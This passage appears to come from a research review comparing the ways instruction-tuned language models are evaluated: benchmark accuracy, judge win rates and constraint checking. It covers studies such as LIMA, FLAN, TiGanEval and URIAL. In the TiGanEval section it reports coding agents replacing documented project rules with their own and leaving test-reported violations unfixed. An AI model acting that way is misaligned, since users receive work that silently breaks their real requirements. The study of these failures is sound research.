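Jha and colleagues reported both scores for MPT-7B and MPT-30B, MosaicML's open base models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. They tuned some versions on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on "Instruct" data that MosaicML had assembled with academic tests in mind. The Instruct set had 59,300 examples for the smaller model and 56,200 for the larger. Most Instruct answers were shorter than a paragraph, while LIMA's were several paragraphs long.

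The academic score is an average over 34 benchmarks in five categories. To remove the benefit of guessing, the researchers converted an accuracy of *a* on questions where guessing gives *g* into

(*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

A model that gets 30% of four-option questions right therefore scores 0.05 / 0.75, or about 0.067. For the preference score, GPT-4 compared responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts, in random order, and was told to choose a winner.

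| Base model and tuning data | Benchmark average | Win rate against the LIMA version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, untuned | 0.333 | – |
| 7B, LIMA | 0.341 | – |
| 7B, 5,000 random Instruct examples | 0.356 | 40.9 |
| 7B, all Instruct examples | 0.360 | 45.3 |
| 7B, 5,000 Instruct examples and LIMA | 0.349 | 65.1 |
| 30B, untuned | 0.429 | – |
| 30B, LIMA | 0.439 | – |
| 30B, 1,000 random Instruct examples | 0.466 | 20.5 |
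| 30B, all Instruct examples | 0.461 | 39.3 |
| 30B, 1,000 Instruct examples and LIMA | 0.452 | 46.7 |

At both sizes, the LIMA version did worse than the Instruct versions on the benchmarks but better in GPT-4's evaluations. Jha and colleagues cite this result as evidence of a basic tension between the two ways of testing.

The benchmark ranking depends largely on reading comprehension. At 30 billion parameters, the version tuned on all the Instruct data leads the LIMA version by 0.022 on the average of five categories. Its lead on reading comprehension is 0.146, which adds 0.029 to that average, and the LIMA version is slightly ahead over the other four categories. Reading comprehension datasets supply about three-quarters of the tokens in that Instruct set, so the LIMA version's loss on "34 benchmarks" at this size mostly reflects one skill that the other version was trained on. At 7 billion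 parameters, reading comprehension accounts for about two-thirds of the gap.

The gaps may also be partly noise. Because of the cost, the researchers did not repeat their training runs. A second table in the paper gives untuned MPT-7B an average of 0.324 instead of 0.333, a difference about half the size of the gap between the LIMA version and the full Instruct version. The researchers also used the benchmarks, not win rates, to choose which saved version of each model to test.

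The resemblance between LIMA's training and test prompts can't explain GPT-4's much stronger preference for the LIMA versions. Jha and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from the Instruct test set, and GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA versions. At 30 billion parameters, it chose the LIMA version over the mixed version 66.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% on LIMA's own prompts.

The length and layout of the responses might explain the opposite rankings. LIMA-tuned models wrote more, and often in bullet points, and the researchers did not analyse how much length affected the verdicts. Length could also explain the odd result for the mixed version. It was trained on both kinds of data, so it may have given short answers to the academic-looking prompts and longer ones to LIMA's, and the judge would then have rated it lower on the academic ones.

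### What the examples are and how many there are

A random subset has roughly the same mix of tasks and styles as the full dataset, so comparing the two mostly isolates the effect of quantity. On the benchmarks, this effect was close to zero. The larger model did as well with 1,000 random Instruct examples as with 56,200, and the smaller model did almost as well with 5,000 as with 59,300. Replacing the larger model's 1,000 Instruct examples with 1,000 from LIMA lowered its average from 0.466 to 0.439.

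Jha and colleagues conclude that composition, not size, determines performance, but their own win rates don't entirely fit this. Against the larger LIMA version, the model tuned on all the Instruct data won 39.3% of comparisons and the one tuned on 1,000 of the same examples won 20.5%. Composition still mattered more, since the LIMA version beat both, but GPT-4's verdicts varied with quantity in a way the benchmark scores did not. The full-data version also trained for longer, on 112,400 examples counting repeats, compared with 6,000 for the other.

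Mixing the two kinds of data gave reasonable results on both measures. Adding LIMA's 1,000 examples to the Instruct subset raised the smaller model's win rate from 40.9% to 65.1% and the larger model's from 20.5% to 46.7%. The benchmark averages fell slightly but stayed above those of the models tuned on LIMA alone. Only a sixth of the smaller model's examples came from LIMA, yet it beat the version tuned on LIMA alone. It also trained on six times as many examples, counting repeats, which may explain some of that win.

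A simpler version of InstructGPT supports the same view of composition. Ouyang and colleagues tuned this version of GPT-3 only on the 13,000 or so prompts with labellers' answers. Judges preferred the FLAN model's output to this version's 29.8% of the time and the T0 model's 26.8% of the time, though each was trained on almost seventy times as many distinct examples. The labellers' answers were closer to what the judges wanted, and hundreds of thousands of short academic answers did not make up for the difference.

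These findings weaken the inference from LIMA that tuning adds little because a small dataset is enough. A small dataset can also be enough because it closely matches the test. Jha and colleagues found that a small set of academic examples was enough for benchmarks and a small set of long, helpful answers was enough for evaluation by GPT-4, but neither set was enough for both.

### When a wrong answer wins

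Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found a much sharper reversal in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned one version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics test. They did the same with SubQA, a set of "multihop" questions that require two facts in succession. For example, to say what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film, the model has to identify her as Shirley Temple and then recall her career. GPT-4o compared the two versions' responses, using the instructions that the LIMA researchers had given their judges.

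| Test | Accuracy, LIMA tuning | Accuracy, task tuning | Judge prefers LIMA tuning | Judge prefers task tuning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

The GSM8K figures imply that GPT-4o often chose a wrong answer over a right one. The task-tuned version was right on 46.5% of the problems and the LIMA version on 14.7%, so the task-tuned version alone was right on at least 31.8%. Yet the LIMA version won all but 15.6% of the comparisons. Even if all of those exceptions were problems that only the task-tuned version got right, GPT-4o must have chosen the LIMA version's wrong answer over a right one on at least 16.2% of the problems, or about one in six.

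This calculation relies on the accuracy figures. A scoring program designed for a particular layout might have missed some correct answers in the LIMA version's freer prose. But the judge's choices could be free of such mistakes only if the version's true accuracy were at least about 31%, more than double the reported figure.

The task-tuned model's layout probably counted against it with the judge. GSM8K's training solutions, in the form used here, are short questions, each followed by two asterisks and a line of arithmetic, with four hash marks and a number at the end. A person asking for homework help might reasonably prefer a clearer explanation. The SubQA solutions are easier to read because they introduce a step-by-step answer and end with a plain sentence stating it. With these, the judge and the accuracy score agreed. If both GSM8K versions had used the same layout, the win rates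 might have been quite different.

The agreement on SubQA is modest evidence, because the test had just 100 questions and GPT-4o also graded the accuracy, this time with an answer key. But it shows that preference and accuracy can agree even when the two models have learned very different styles.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained and tested on problems from the same source, which FLAN's rule for unseen tasks would have forbidden. The 32-point gap in accuracy therefore shows that training on school mathematics improves accuracy on school mathematics, not that tuning gives a model a general skill of following instructions. The result is still a fair criticism of the judge, since someone who asks a mathematics question wants the right number however the model learned to find it.

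More recent divergences, such as those in Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint training and in Han and Huang's experiment, have been milder.

### What more examples add

The LIMA study had found that a sixteenfold increase in data did not raise a model judge's grades. Raghavendra and colleagues looked for the same plateau on objective tests, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models. They tuned each model on increasing numbers of examples and fitted the scores with a power law,

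*P* = *aD*^(1/*b*),

where *P* is the score, *D* is the number of tuning examples, and *a* and *b* are constants for each model and task. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by the same factor, 10^(1/*b*). A larger *b* means a flatter curve.

The table gives values calculated from their fitted curves for Llama 3 8B. HumanEval+ is a set of programming problems. Conifer and Dolly are two tuning datasets they tried for IFEval.

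| Test and tuning data | *b* | Fitted score at 100 examples | Fitted score at 1,000 | Relative gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 35% |
| SubQA | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 34% |
| HumanEval+ | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 10% |
| IFEval, Conifer | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 21% |
| IFEval, Dolly | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 12% |

IFEval scores kept rising with more data, but the kind of data mattered more. Conifer's prompts contain many constraints, as IFEval's do, while Dolly's are ordinary requests, such as asking how to start running. On the fitted curves, 1,000 Conifer examples give a score of 55.5, compared with 48.8 for all 15,000 Dolly examples.

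The curves are rough guides, more reliable for the upward trend than for its exact shape. Each rests on at most six dataset sizes, and the formula wrongly gives the untuned model a score of zero. The SubQA curve predicts 28% at 1,000 examples, but the comparison with LIMA tuning reported 36%. The paper also fits Llama 3 8B on Conifer twice, with *b* at 11.90 in one place and 13.52 in another.

Scores kept rising after a thousand examples, which counts against the superficial alignment hypothesis if one expected them to level off there, as a simple reading of LIMA suggests. But each further gain of the same proportion required ten times as much data, and a better base model helped more. According to the curves, Llama 3 70B scored 53% on GSM8K after 100 examples, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 47% after 1,000. In general, a base model that started ahead on a task stayed ahead throughout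 tuning.

To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the Llama 3 models' wrong responses before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples, and the full training set. GPT-4o checked each response separately for format and reasoning errors, and in mathematics for calculation errors too. Format errors levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling. Someone who glanced at the responses after 100 examples could easily have thought the model had learned the task.

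The researchers support their interpretation with correlations across the smaller model's tuning stages. Reasoning errors tracked total mistakes very closely (*r*² of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.99 for multihop questions), and format errors tracked them somewhat less closely (0.93 and 0.83). These correlations are weak evidence because there were only four stages, and because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem nearly always contains faulty reasoning or arithmetic, so the two counts were bound to fall together. Format errors levelled off early, which is better evidence because the method did not guarantee it.

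Better reasoning in the responses could come from a new skill or from more reliable use of an old one, and counting errors can't show which. Raghavendra and colleagues call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", on the assumption that it predicts a plateau after very few examples.

In a further experiment, on knowledge, the researchers wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each of 100 news events from after March 2023, when the base model's training data ends. For example, they asked which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and who that artist's father is. They compared the Llama 3 8B base model with a version tuned on older two-step questions. With the relevant event stated in the prompt, the base model answered 49% of the direct questions and 34% of the two-step ones, and the tuned version answered 86% and 71%.

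They conclude that tuning helps a model to absorb and use new knowledge. But each prompt contained the answer to its direct question, and the base model still missed half of these questions, so many of its failures must have come from not answering in the expected way. Tuning raised scores on both kinds of question by 37 points, which also suggests that better two-step reasoning was not the main source of the gain. A version tuned on LIMA's data, which trained it to answer questions but not questions of this kind, reached 58% and 48%. Learning to answer at all seems to account for some of the improvement, and training on this type of task for more.

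Tuning raised the score on direct questions from 8% to 32% before the researchers supplied any of the news. The tuning data did not contain these events, so either the base model had learned more of the answers than it gave, or the tuned version was better at guessing.

### Imitating ChatGPT

The conflict in the GSM8K comparison might reflect GPT-4o's preferences as the judge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a similar conflict with human judges in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models on ChatGPT's responses, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the tuned models' responses to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's. They rated around 70% of the best model's responses as good as or better than ChatGPT's.

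The tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on academic tests including MMLU, programming problems, and Natural Questions (factual questions with short answers). A later version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added GSM8K, where more imitation data again brought little improvement.

One pair of responses shows how the workers could miss this. The prompt is a question about how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both begin with an overview, list several differences and finish with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, but every difference in the imitation model's list is wrong. A worker who didn't know the subject would have needed to look it up, but had little reason to because both answers are written with equal confidence.

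As with the mathematics problems in GSM8K, accuracy on Natural Questions depended on how closely the training data resembled the test. Training on roughly 100,000 varied ChatGPT outputs did not improve accuracy, but training on 6,000 examples that ChatGPT had written to resemble the benchmark's questions improved it greatly and brought the model close to ChatGPT.

The prompts for MMLU and Natural Questions also included worked examples, which showed what kind of answer to give. Tuning therefore had less to add than it did for FLAN, whose base model struggled without examples. This makes the flat accuracy scores less surprising, but also weak evidence about whether the models had become better at following instructions. Gudibande and colleagues themselves say that instruction following improved a great deal. The imitation models kept to the request, which untuned models often failed to do.

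Larger base models improved both the workers' ratings and the benchmark scores, while more imitation data soon stopped improving either. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should focus on better base models. They used accuracy to argue for pretraining, whereas the FLAN researchers had used it to argue for tuning. Both sides have used win rates too. LIMA's supporters took a high win rate after 1,000 examples as a sign that the model's ability came from pretraining, and many people had taken the high ratings of imitation models as a sign that cheap tuning could make up for a weaker base. In each case the conclusion depended on what the researchers varied and which model they chose as the standard of comparison, as well as on the measure.

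## Whether the three scores measure one ability

A stronger language model usually does better on every test. In 2023, GPT-4 beat smaller models on academic questions, in people's preferences and on IFEval. So one could object that the three scores imperfectly measure a single ability, and that the reversals in the MPT and GSM8K comparisons are oddities.

The objection is correct about models in general, but it combines two separate comparisons. Suppose researchers tune three base models on exam questions, then tune fresh copies on conversations, with these invented results.

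| Base model | Tuning data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Exam questions | 40 | 15 |
| Weak | Conversations | 36 | 35 |
| Middling | Exam questions | 55 | 30 |
| Middling | Conversations | 51 | 50 |
| Strong | Exam questions | 70 | 45 |
| Strong | Conversations | 66 | 65 |

Accuracy and win rate both rise as the base model gets stronger, whichever kind of tuning data is used. Their correlation across all six models is 0.66. But on every base model, switching the tuning data from exam questions to conversations lowers accuracy by 4 points and raises the win rate by 20. The correlation hides these opposite effects because it also includes the differences between base models. Since the dispute is about tuning, comparisons that keep the base model fixed matter most.

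### Four base models and twelve datasets

Wang, Ivison and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023). They tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data mixture, and they tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of twelve datasets. The win rates come from an early version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compared each response with one from DaVinci003. The table shows all four base models and five of the twelve datasets.

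| What varied | Version | MMLU accuracy | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | OPT 6.7B | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Base model | Pythia 6.9B | 34.8 | 23.5 |
| Base model | LLaMA 7B | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Tuning data | Flan V2 (academic tasks) | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Tuning data | CoT (academic tasks with worked reasoning) | 44.2 | 6.0 |
| Tuning data | Alpaca | 45.0 | 21.9 |
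| Tuning data | Open Assistant (written by people) | 43.3 | 58.1 |
| Tuning data | ShareGPT (users' chatbot conversations) | 49.3 | 70.5 |

The correlation between the two scores, calculated from the full results, is 0.99 across the four base models but only 0.21 across the twelve datasets. The correlation across datasets falls to about zero without Self-instruct, which was generated by the original GPT-3 and led to poor scores on both measures.

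The correlation is low partly because the choice of tuning data barely affected MMLU scores. Apart from Self-instruct, every version scored between 42.5 and 50.6, while win rates ranged from 3.2% to 70.5%. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis would expect this, because MMLU tests knowledge. But the choice of data greatly affected scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. LLaMA 13B scored 14.5 before tuning, 40.0 after tuning on CoT and 4.0 after *Super-NaturalInstructions*. So even the accuracy benchmarks measure abilities that respond very differently to the same training.

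Wang and colleagues found that no dataset was best at everything. They also found a correlation of 0.96 between a version's win rate and the average number of unique tokens in its responses. They doubt that GPT-4 judged responses only by this number, but they conclude that its preferences may reflect more than capability.

Human judgements partly supported GPT-4's. Eighteen researchers and students assessed four of the models on 332 instructions, and their preferences largely followed the other scores. However, GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on the full mixture a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model tuned only on human-written data (43.4%), while the human judges more often found the larger model's responses acceptable. A response was acceptable if it answered the request without significant errors or repetition.

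### Weak agreement or none

The claim of no correlation in *Style Outweighs Substance*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, is stronger than some of the paper's own figures support. The paper compares eight leading models on two collections of tests with answer keys, LiveBench and HELM, and on two preference tests, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard (an automatic test with 500 questions). The four correlations between a test with answer keys and a preference test range from 0.40 to 0.68, so the two kinds of test agree to some extent. Tests of the same kind agree more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between LiveBench and HELM and 0.81 between Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard.

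Noise lowers correlations, so weak agreement can occur even when two tests measure the same thing. This is a real concern with leaderboards. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 models, warn that overall leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise. A standard correction divides the correlation between two kinds of test by the agreement one could expect if only noise separated them:

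corrected *r* = *r*(between kinds) / √(*r*(within first kind) × *r*(within second kind)).

The four correlations between kinds average 0.56, and correcting for measurement error raises this to 0.56 / √(0.94 × 0.81), or about 0.64. This suggests two overlapping abilities. But eight models are too few for a precise estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.9. Choosing only leading models also narrows the range of ability, which tends to lower correlations.

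The same researchers made a comparison that bears more directly on tuning, scoring versions of one base model, Llama 3 8B. Some versions had only supervised tuning, and others had further training with DPO. Their benchmark, SOS-Bench, combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. It has over 152,000 questions, each with a known answer.

| Tuning | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
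|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu data | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tülu data, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie data | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie data, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat data | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat data, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

The Magpie version won about four times as often as the Tülu version but scored lower on all three objective measures. DPO more than doubled its win rate, but its instruction-following score rose by only 1.9 points, within the margin of error of about 3.4. Its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points, well outside the margin of 0.5. Across the six versions, win rate and instruction following correlate at about −0.6, though the versions come from only three sets of supervised data.

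Larger supervised datasets also went with higher scores on all three objective measures, especially instruction following, but not on Arena-Hard. A researcher who used only Arena-Hard could have concluded, as LIMA did from ChatGPT's grades, that more data was of little use. These ready-made datasets differed in more than size, so the trend is weaker evidence about the effect of size than LIMA's controlled doubling of data from one source.

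To learn what the judge was rewarding, the researchers rewrote the responses of the version with the highest win rate. A sarcastic tone reduced its score by 96%, and compressing the responses without removing factual claims reduced it by 63%. Making one important fact in each response wrong reduced it by only 13%. These results are better evidence that style affected the verdicts than the paper's near-perfect correlation between judges' ratings for style and their overall verdicts. The same judge gave both ratings, so a good overall impression may have raised the one for style.

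### Looking for a separate factor

Factor analysis, a method that psychologists use to study intelligence tests, tries to explain many scores by a few underlying skills. Applied to language models, it approximates a model's score on test *j* as

score*ⱼ* ≈ *bⱼ* + λ*ⱼ*₁θ₁ + λ*ⱼ*₂θ₂ + … + λ*ⱼd*θ*d*,

where θ₁ to θ*d* are the model's levels of *d* skills, *bⱼ* is a constant for the test, and each λ, called a loading, measures how much the test depends on a skill. If a single skill explained nearly everything, the objection would have strong support.

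A few numbers capture much of what benchmarks share. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) proposes extracting such a measure of capability from standard benchmarks to predict performance on harder tasks. But Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component in this work is largely a stand-in for model size. If so, the component resembles the strength of the base model in the invented table, and it explains why scores rise together but not what tuning changes.

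The skills an analysis can find also depend on the tests it includes. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three factors in the HELM results: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Instruction-tuned models tended to do better on reasoning and worse on language modelling. Instruction following was not one of the factors, but the analysis was unlikely to find it because it used tasks such as question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis.

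It does appear when the data include IFEval. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, analysed twelve benchmarks and found that three skills gave the best predictions. They named them reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, and IFEval depended heavily on the third. In their model, the level of skill *k* in model family *i* is

θ*ᵢₖ* = α*ᵢₖ* + β*ₖ*₁ log *s* + β*ₖ*₂ log *t* + β*ₖ*₃ log *s* log *t*,

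where *s* is the number of parameters and *t* the number of training tokens. The β values are the same for all families. The researchers treat a base model and its tuned version as separate families, so the difference between their α values estimates the effect of tuning on each skill.

Tuning strongly raised instruction following in every model family the paper plots, and had a much larger effect than differences in model size or training tokens. Its effects on knowledge were mixed. For reasoning, the paper reports a moderate negative effect in one passage and no clear pattern in another.

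These results favour crediting tuning for this skill, but the factor depends on the number of skills assumed. With two skills instead of three, instruction following merges with other abilities, and with four the interpretation also fails. Factor analysis allows many equally good solutions, so Maia Polo and colleagues chose one that was easy to interpret and named the skills by their own judgement. More importantly, only one of the twelve tests, IFEval, measures constraint following. Because the factor rests mostly on that test, it may represent a general habit of doing what users ask, or familiarity with IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint. Including IFBench or similar tests would help to distinguish these possibilities.

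In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) took account of the base model, as the objection requires. Their data covered over 1,500 models and six benchmarks. Among models tuned from four popular bases, they found three linked factors. General reasoning influenced instruction following, which influenced advanced mathematics. Pretraining mostly determined general reasoning, and IFEval again tracked instruction following.

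When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the first factor became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. They consider the link from instruction following to mathematics more robust. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists instruction following as a separate skill, but it too relies on IFEval.

On balance, constraint following seems partly separate from the abilities that academic tests measure. But the studies that used IFEval leave out win rates, because the leaderboard that supplied their data has no preference test. They therefore cannot show whether win rates would form another factor or divide between the existing ones.

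### Four abilities in one request

Suppose a user pastes three invoices and writes, "Which of these are overdue? Give only the invoice numbers." A good response requires several abilities. The model has to recognise that the user wants the invoices checked, not summarised, compare the dates correctly, and make the numbers easy to read. It also has to give only the numbers, without adding a friendly remark about late fees.

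| Ability | Held-out accuracy | Win rate | Constraint checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the task | Needed, but often easy to guess | Usually needed | Rarely needed |
| Having the knowledge or skill | Needed | Rewarded if the judge notices mistakes | Needed for harder constraints, such as counting |
| Presenting the response well | Matters only if the scorer requires a set form | Strongly rewarded | Matters only if a constraint concerns it |
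| Obeying stated limits | Mostly a matter of using an allowed answer | Rewarded if the judge checks | Needed |

No score isolates one of these abilities. When Kung and Peng lightly tuned a model, for example, its accuracy rose mainly because it gave an allowed answer more often, not because it chose better among the allowed answers.

Mathematics scores may also partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. Jin and colleagues tuned three base models on about 500 examples of IFEval's instruction data, and the models' scores on a set of hard mathematics problems rose. They suggest that some of the mathematical gains reported after post-training may therefore come from better instruction following. However, they describe the improvement only as "non-negligible", and tuning on any well-written responses might have raised the scores for other reasons.

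The dispute about pretraining and tuning may therefore need a separate answer for each ability. Pretraining could supply most of the knowledge needed to compare the dates, while tuning makes the model give only the invoice numbers. Those claims would conflict only if someone called both abilities "instruction following" and insisted that they come from a single source.

### Requirements the user does not state

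A note below the invoices might record that the customer has already paid one of them. The user did not ask the model to leave out paid invoices, but would not want to chase the customer for one. Noticing this takes a fifth ability, inferring requirements from the situation.

The three scores largely fail to measure the ability to infer what a prompt leaves unstated. Constraint checkers test only what the prompt states, and academic tests usually define the task in full. A judge could give credit for noticing the payment, but only if the judge had noticed it too.

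*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with TiGanEval, a set of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks for agents. In one example, payments to an online shop often time out, and the user tells the agent, "Add a retry module to pay again". The records show that the shop has usually charged the customer before the timeout, so an agent that simply adds retries will charge people twice.

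Every task has five requirements, which the agent can discover from the project's code, its records or experiments. Under the full condition, the instruction states all five. Under the partial condition, it covers at most two, and none in 39% of tasks. The prompt tells the agent to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate. A third, literal condition uses the same short instruction, but the agent has to treat it as complete. An agent succeeds only if its work meets all five requirements. The table shows four of the eight frontier models.

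| Model | Full, first attempt (%) | Partial, first attempt (%) | Literal, first attempt (%) | Partial, by fourth attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 29.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 10.9 | 62.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 | 31.3 |

On the first attempt, the eight models lost between 53 and 67 points when part of the specification was missing. All-or-nothing scoring makes the loss look larger, as strict scoring by prompt does on IFEval. The average share of requirements met fell less, by 23 to 43 points. These models could usually do the work when given the full specification, so lack of technical skill can't explain most of the loss.

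After a failed attempt, a simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and gave a new instruction. This helped, but even after four attempts every model succeeded less often than it did on a first attempt with full instructions. Agents often fixed the reported case without satisfying the underlying rule. Adding a separate planning phase did not raise first-attempt success for any of the three models tested with it.

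The literal agents did what IFEval rewards, meeting the stated requirements and adding nothing, and they did worst. But an agent that infers more than the user said may guess wrongly or make unwanted changes. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by having people check that the evidence for each requirement pointed to only one correct behaviour. Real projects are often less clear. In 100 real coding sessions, the researchers found that 56% of the initial instructions left out something necessary, and that an agent could have inferred only about half of the useful requirements that users added later.

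The researchers also examined 100 failed attempts under the partial condition, including some by four smaller models. In 72 of them, the main fault was mishandling the available evidence. Sometimes the agent never looked for the decisive record, and sometimes it replaced a documented rule with its own. In 21 cases, a test the agent ran printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it.

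## How the untuned model is questioned

In TiGanEval, the same agents succeeded far more often when the instruction stated every requirement. Base models are even more sensitive to what a prompt contains, and this affects every estimate of what tuning adds. The gain from tuning is a difference between two scores,

gain = *S*(tuned model, *p*) − *S*(base model, *q*),

where *S* is the average score on a test, and *p* and *q* are the prompts in which each model receives the questions. The prompts need not match. By changing only *q*, a researcher can make the gain large, small or negative without changing either model.

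### Asking for a French sentence

Wei and colleagues worded FLAN's instructions as one would for a person, and the base model scored near zero with them on most tasks that call for written text. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, for example, it wrote "The dog runs after the cat". They therefore gave the base model prompts that other researchers had written for GPT-3, which imitate the kind of text used in pretraining. One such NLI prompt ends with "true, false, or neither? answer:", so the most natural next word is a label. Wei and colleagues did not adjust these prompts to suit their own model.

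Testing the base model with the GPT-3 prompt made the reported gain from tuning smaller. If the base model had scored near zero on French-to-English translation, the gain would have been almost all of FLAN's score. The gain was 28.3 points with the GPT-3 prompt and 0.8 points when the base model was given five solved examples.

The table gives the gain on six tests, calculated from Wei and colleagues' scores.

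| Test | No examples for either model | Examples for the base model only | Examples for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 28.3 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 13.2 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 36.6 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| SST-2, sentiment | 41.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| ANLI R1, difficult NLI | 8.1 | 8.7 | 5.2 |
| StoryCloze, story endings | 12.7 | 8.5 | 9.6 |

FLAN usually had more examples than the base model in the last column, which if anything favours tuning. It still translated into Romanian worse than the base model did with five examples. But on ANLI and StoryCloze, FLAN was at least five points ahead in every column.

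Which column to use depends on what one wants to know. To test whether a base model does what people ask, one should prompt it as people would and accept a score near zero, but to test whether it can translate, one should give it examples. The usual baseline, a GPT-3 prompt without examples, measures neither well, because the base model never received the instruction it might have ignored and didn't get enough help to show what it could do.

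Researchers can also search for a good prompt automatically. In prompt tuning, they put a few vectors in front of each input and train them while leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Wei and colleagues did this with ten vectors for both FLAN and its base model, on eight tasks of types excluded from FLAN's tuning. With 32 training examples per task, FLAN averaged 78.1 and the base model 63.8. With the full training sets, they averaged 87.4 and 79.2. Better prompts therefore reduced FLAN's lead from about 14 points to 8.

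### Three examples in place of tuning

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how much of a tuned model's response its base model would have chosen too. Their method has three steps:

1. They give a question to a tuned model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and record its response, taking the most probable token each time.
2. At each position in the response, they give the base model the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
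3. They find the tuned model's next token in the base model's ranking of possible tokens.

Across 1,000 questions, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens often belonged to stock phrases, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or to refusals. For a question about the smallest dog breed, the base model already ranked "Chihuahua" first. Lin and colleagues found that tuning changed a similarly small share of tokens in two other pairs of models, and the differences were concentrated early in the response. They take this as direct evidence that tuning mainly teaches a style.

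The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the base model always predicts the next token from text the tuned model has written. When it ranks "Chihuahua", the tuned model has already begun to answer. On its own, the base model might have written another question about dogs. In a 200-token response, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of these near the start can determine whether the user gets an answer at all. Much of any fluent text is also easy to predict, so the 77.7% needs a comparison, such as the figure for answers by human experts.

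The percentage also gives every token equal weight, which none of the usual scores do. Under those scores, answering "yes" instead of "no" loses all the credit for accuracy, and a single comma can break a constraint.

Lin and colleagues then tried using a prompt instead of tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every question. The prompt begins with a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, adapted from the one for Llama 2 Chat. Three questions with example answers follow, about common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers have a friendly opening, a numbered list where one is useful, and a short closing paragraph. The answer about torture refuses and offers advice.

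For the test, GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5 the responses to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy. ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to 200 harmful or malicious requests. The average covers all six scores.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, question in a simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
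| Llama 2 7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, tuned | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, tuned | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, question in a simple template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, tuned | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

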